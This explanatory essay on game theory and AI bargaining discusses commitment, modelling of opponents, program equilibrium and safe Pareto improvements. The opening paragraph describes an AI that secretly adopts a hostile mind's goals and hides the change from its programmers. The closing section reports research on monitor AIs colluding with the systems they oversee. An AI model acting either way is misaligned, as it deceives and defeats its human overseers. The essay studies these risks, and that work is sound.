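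One reason to limit an AI's modelling of other agents is strategic. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes an AI that works out what a hostile and very capable mind would do. The AI concludes that this mind will cause something terrible unless the AI adopts the mind's goals and hides the change from its programmers. It then gives in to a threat that reached it only through its own reasoning. An AI that could not model such a mind would be as hard to threaten as Schelling's buyer who receives no mail.

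A commenter on the page is unconvinced by this concern, arguing that an AI with that much computing power would probably already be thinking about how to think, so the question is whether it can judge its own robustness. The reply is that designers might build an AI that deliberately uses only a fraction of its abilities. If that AI modelled a smaller but hostile mind in detail, the hostile mind would not be under the same restraint.

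Such a system would be difficult to build. Designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model people or things that people partly influence. They would also have to allow enough harmless reasoning for the system to be useful. A commenter on *Behaviorist genie* doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also thinks something would be deeply wrong with an AI that was safe only as long as it never thought about people.

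Garrabrant and Kumar (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a broader case for AI that does not model people. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people check the plan. If the AI knows what people tend to approve of, the plan may look good without being good. If it knows only about transit, their approval is better evidence that the plan is good. They compare this to an exam, which is a better test of a student who studied the material than of one who studied past exams. They also give a strategic reason, which is that an AI that accurately represents what people value gives others something to threaten.

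But they acknowledge that the transit system is for people, so it is hard to design without modelling them at all. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them. An AI without a model of people would also struggle to interpret vague instructions. And people who supervise an AI's reasoning will inevitably teach it something about themselves.

#### Whether a capable model can lose the ability

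Garrabrant and Kumar suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learn from human text, so they would have to lose their existing ability to model people.

The way language models solve a classic theory-of-mind task suggests that their ability to model other agents would be difficult to remove cleanly. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B, which carry information between parts of a text. They took pairs of similar prompts, replaced one head's output in one prompt with its output from the other, and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

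One group of heads responded when a belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The same heads played much the same roles in two tasks that involve no minds, one about what an out-of-date photograph showed and the other about a copied variable in a Python program after the original had changed. The pattern of effects across heads in the belief task correlated at 0.90 with that in the code task and at 0.76 with that in the photograph task. Adding a signal from the photograph task shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than adding one from the belief task itself.

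If a model uses the same machinery for beliefs, photographs and code, removing it would probably damage other abilities besides modelling minds. The evidence for shared machinery is limited, because transfer into the code task was much weaker and the study does not rule out additional machinery specific to beliefs. Predicting a rival in a negotiation also takes much more than noticing that someone's information is out of date.

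Researchers have had more success in removing dangerous factual knowledge. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, located the parts of a model that mattered most for answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and changed only those. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, while it kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. A cruder method that changed the whole model kept only 87.4% for a similar amount of forgetting. But sufficiently strong retraining partly restored the knowledge.

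This makes it plausible that a capable model could lack a particular body of knowledge, such as facts about one rival. It is weaker evidence that such a model could lack the general ability to model minds, which many tasks draw on. Partial recovery also matters for the second test, because an agent's owner could show others a model that has forgotten and then secretly retrain it.

A model's statements about minds are not a reliable check either. Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings, and *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) examines whether this also harms their theory of mind. Its title indicates that self-attribution and theory of mind can vary independently, so a model that avoids attributing a mind to itself may still be good at predicting others.

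### An agent that could look but promises not to

An agent could instead keep its ability to model others and promise not to use it in a particular negotiation. In the Copenhagen experiment, some second players did this by openly refusing to see a demand, and the experimenters enforced their choice. Outside a laboratory, others will often have only imperfect evidence that an agent has kept its promise.

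#### Promises that others observe imperfectly

In 1995, the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even slight errors in what others observe can make a commitment worthless. In the card game with peeking, for example, each player averages 3 if the first has not peeked and the second trusts this, but only 2 if he suspects she has and copies the colour she names.

Suppose she promises not to peek, and he has a detector that gives the wrong reading 5% of the time. If he is certain she will keep her promise, he will dismiss any report of a peek as an error. But then she can peek without consequence and get 6 instead of 3, so he cannot be certain. Unless the players randomise, in the only equilibrium outcome he copies her and both get 2, as if she had never promised.

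Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that randomising can rescue the commitment. In the card game, she can peek about 2.6% of the time. This is often enough that a report of a peek has a one-in-three chance of being right, so he can no longer dismiss it. He copies her 80% of the time after such a report and otherwise names the opposite colour. Her two options are then worth the same:

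$$\underbrace{3-0.05\times0.8\times1}_{\text{not peeking}} \;=\; \underbrace{6-0.95\times0.8\times4}_{\text{peeking}} \;=\; 2.96$$

She gets nearly the full value of her promise in an equilibrium where she sometimes breaks it by peeking. As the detector improves, she peeks less and her payoff approaches 3. If the detector is wrong more than 20% of the time, this equilibrium disappears and she gets only 2. Even with a good detector, there is still an equilibrium in which both get 2.

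Errors in observation matter less in Chicken. If a driver's rival is certain to swerve because he believes she won't look, she would learn nothing new by looking. Such errors matter most when a player would gain from looking secretly even though the other player believes her promise not to look and acts on it.

#### The cost of looking in secret

An agent that breaks its promise may have to hide the results. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) gives the example of the Allies in the Second World War, who could not act on every German message they decoded without revealing that they had broken the code.

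In Wang's model, one player secretly knows the other's choice in every round. He gets 1 whenever he acts on this knowledge and 0 whenever he chooses wrong on purpose. The other player thinks he is guessing, estimates his success rate from what she sees, and leaves for good once her estimate passes a threshold.

Suppose she starts as if she had already seen him guess right once and wrong seven times, and will leave if her estimate of his chance of guessing right exceeds 1/4. One correct guess raises the estimate to 2/9, and a second in a row would raise it to 3/10. His best choice after the first correct guess depends on his patience, measured by δ, the value to him of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

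| His patience | His best plan after one correct guess |
|---|---|
| δ below 0.755 | Guess right again at once, and lose her |
| δ between 0.755 and 0.819 | Miss twice on purpose, then guess right twice and lose her |
| δ above 0.819 | Keep her forever by missing often enough |

The lower threshold is where δ² + δ³ = 1, because missing twice replaces one success now with successes two and three rounds later. Each later success takes three misses, so the upper threshold is where δ³ + δ⁴ = 1. A patient player therefore ends up guessing right only one time in four, although he knows the answer every time.

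Secret looking is less profitable when it has to be concealed, but it is still tempting. Wang also acknowledges that the other player in the model is mechanical. A real opponent might notice three misses before every success and work out what was happening.

Wang describes a related model by Barrachina and colleagues, in which a company spies on a monopolist whose market it may enter. More accurate spying benefits the monopolist when both companies know how accurate it is, but benefits the spy when only the spy knows. An agent that secretly breaks its promise not to look therefore gets the benefit of looking without the disadvantage of a rival who expects it.

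#### What a promise not to look can cover

An AI agent might make its promise to limit its modelling of an opponent easier to check by negotiating on a server that records everything it reads. The record would show whether the agent had opened its opponent's code, but not what it had worked out for itself. As Soto argued about updateless agents, an agent learns something about what its opponent will do just by thinking about the opponent's incentives.

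Two agents that both refuse to model each other can do well when there is an obvious fair division, as in the Copenhagen game. Chicken has no obvious fair division, so they will sometimes crash.

### An agent that knows but limits its response

An agent could also learn whatever it can about others but restrict how it uses that knowledge, like the driver in a game of chicken who sees the other car but has torn off her steering wheel. Unlike her, a carefully designed agent can respond so that others gain nothing by exploiting it, without making a crash certain.

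#### A rule for unfair demands

Suppose two players are dividing $10 in an ultimatum game. If the responder accepts any offer, a proposer who can predict this will offer $1. If she rejects every offer below $5, she gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4.99 because he thinks it is fair.

Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests accepting unfair offers some of the time. If the responder considers $5 fair, she accepts a lower offer *q* with probability

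$$\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}$$

When he offers her $4, he keeps $6 if she accepts. If she accepted exactly 5/6 of the time, he would expect $5, the same as from a fair offer. The exponent makes her accept slightly less often, so he expects slightly less than $5. The table rounds her acceptance rates to whole percentages. Its last column uses the rates at which people accepted offers in one experiment.

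| Offer | She accepts | He expects | She expects | He would average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the rule prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests that the extra harshness may make sense if some responders are too lenient. If most accept $3 with 70% probability but more than one in 14 accept it with 90% probability, a proposer who can't tell them apart gains by offering $3.

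In the division game, the rule would also help the AI agent, which can foresee that a human will write 9. The agent could write 1 with probability 55% and otherwise make a demand that leaves them both with nothing. The human would then average $4.95 from writing 9, compared with $5 from writing 5, so the agent can use its foresight without giving the human a reason to exploit it.

The rule works only if it binds the agent. Once she has been offered $4, accepting for certain is worth $4, while following the rule is worth only $3.32. A proposer who suspects that she will give in has no reason to offer more. The rule also cannot deter someone who committed to a demand before learning about it, as can happen in a commitment race.

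Two agents who honestly disagree about what is fair can still gain from a deal, though less than if they had agreed. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky considers two players who get 8 each if they fail to agree. One thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks 11 for the first player and 13 for the second is fair. They could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each then gets less than the other's idea of fairness would give them, so neither gains by exaggerating what is fair.

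Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player exactly what the other considers fair, in this case 11 and 12, which would leave both better off than 10 and 11. But a commenter objected that each player's payoff would no longer depend on how much they allowed the other to have, so a slightly spiteful player could reduce the other's share without losing anything. Even a small penalty would discourage this. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. These methods all take an idea of fairness as given, and Yudkowsky says nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles.

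#### Programs that read each other

An agent can commit to a rule by acting through a program that others can read. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1.

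This equilibrium is fragile because a single extra space in the code makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that instead look for a mathematical proof about the opponent's behaviour. These programs can cooperate with programs written differently, but never cooperate with one that defects against them.

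Surprisingly, two such programs can cooperate, even though each seems to wait for the other. Duclaux and colleagues describe a simple version that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When this program meets a copy of itself, both cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. The programs can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead them to cooperate, so, given enough room for the proof, they find one and cooperate.

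Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019, based on simulation that stops at random:

1. With a small probability, say 1%, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program.
3. Do whatever the simulated opponent does.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program happens to cooperate without simulating its opponent. The program that simulated it copies that move, as does every program further up the chain, so both players cooperate. The chain contains 100 programs on average. A program that always defects averages 1.03 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, the same average as a defector gets in the chain of joint simulations described earlier.

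Here, a limit on modelling makes cooperation possible, because two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. The limit can be public, it works when two copies meet, and an opponent can exploit it only 1% of the time. However, it is meant to let the program finish rather than to make an opponent back down, and the program still relies on an accurate simulation the other 99% of the time.

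#### Revealing information conditionally

Programs that read each other can still fail to agree if their owners have secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which one country offers another a share of disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If the second country is strong and the offer is too low for it to accept, they go to war. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point.

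Suppose the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. The first country gains 2 from a sneak attack on the right place and loses 3 from one on the wrong place. It would lose 0.5 on average by guessing, so it does not launch a sneak attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike and gain 2. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead even though both countries would have preferred a settlement.

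In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, a player discloses information only to another player whose program has committed to using it in an agreed way. The second country admits inspectors only if the first country's program will use the inspectors' findings to set a fair offer and will not attack the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this makes any achievable set of payoffs an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player to while keeping their own information secret. This includes every efficient outcome. The first country gains by visibly limiting its use of a better model, because the second country would not otherwise let it have one. The theorem assumes that players can verify the disclosed information and make binding commitments, and they say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

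#### Making conflict less destructive

Agents may still lock in incompatible demands, as in a commitment race. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses ways to make the resulting conflict less harmful.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to agents' bargaining strategies that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents keep their demands and change what happens if the demands clash, so they do not have to agree on what is fair.

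One example is a renegotiation program. Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over a successor's values. One will demand half the influence, and the other will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. Each can submit a program that makes the same demand but proposes fighting without doomsday devices if bargaining fails and the other has submitted such a program too. They will still fight, but less destructively.

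Another example is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor for others to threaten instead of the original one. The successor might want to protect a worthless painting, and give in to threats against it as readily as to threats against its real interests. If the painting is slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer will target it. If the blackmailer then carries out the threat, it destroys only the painting.

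These changes help only if the agents do not respond to less harmful conflict by becoming more aggressive. Suppose a crash in Chicken gives each driver −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in 13 and averages 2.92. If they agree to make crashes less severe, so that each gets 1 instead of −10, and keep driving as before, their average rises to 2.99. But if they adapt, each will go straight half of the time and average only 2.5, which is worse than before the agreement.

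DiGiovanni gives three reasons why an agent might refuse to take part:

- Others who take part may demand more because conflict has become less costly.
- Others who refuse to take part may bargain more aggressively against those who do.
- Agents may insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

The agenda proposes two conditions to prevent higher demands. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other would not take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other would refuse, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether both are necessary.

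Existing proofs that agents would choose to take part also assume that each agent can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. This is much harder than checking what the other does.

AI systems or their developers might also rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use these improvements without special effort, but does not consider this certain enough to rely on. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background information.

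### The three designs against the four tests

| Test | Cannot model minds | Could look but promises not to | Knows but limits its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can verify it | Hard, since a model can hide or regain an ability | Possible for what it reads, but not for what it deduces | Possible if others can read the program that will act |
| No gain from breaking it secretly | The agent cannot break it, but its owner might | Often fails, because a secret look can be profitable | Fails if the agent can change its mind, and passes if its program is final |
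| Survives meeting its equal | Depends on what the designers built in | Works if there is an obvious fair outcome | Agents lose a little when they disagree about fairness |
| Not open to exploitation | Resists threats it cannot understand, but not opponents who learn its habits | Resists aggressive demands, but may miss signs of cheating | Removes the profit from exploitation, except by those who committed earlier |

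Limiting the agent's response does best on these tests, mainly because the agent can still distinguish a bully from a partner with a different idea of fairness. This advantage depends on visible, binding programs, and a promise not to look would also be much stronger if others could verify it as thoroughly as they can verify those programs. But limiting the response also limits modelling least, because the agent must recognise an unfair demand to apply a rule for it, and must understand the other side's program to use conditional disclosure. An agent that cannot model others may still be useful for tasks such as designing materials, where it rarely has to bargain.

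### What transparency can cost other people

The four tests consider only the agents dealing with each other. If one AI system is supposed to monitor another and report its misconduct, cooperation between them is collusion against the people relying on the monitor. Duclaux and colleagues therefore examined how much two programs need to know about each other to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

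They used eight simple programs and varied transparency and caution. Transparency, which ranged from 0 to 1, was the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removed. Caution was how confident a program had to be that its opponent was worth cooperating with. They then calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common.

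When caution was 0.8 and signals were based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When caution was 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for full cooperation, or 0.07 if the signals compared the programs' code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify each other exactly.

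A developer who lets AI systems inspect each other so that they can trust each other's limits may therefore also help them collude. Keeping a monitor from learning much about the system it watches could be useful even if neither of them benefits. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and how they interpret the signals. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same pattern in advanced language models but have not yet tested them.
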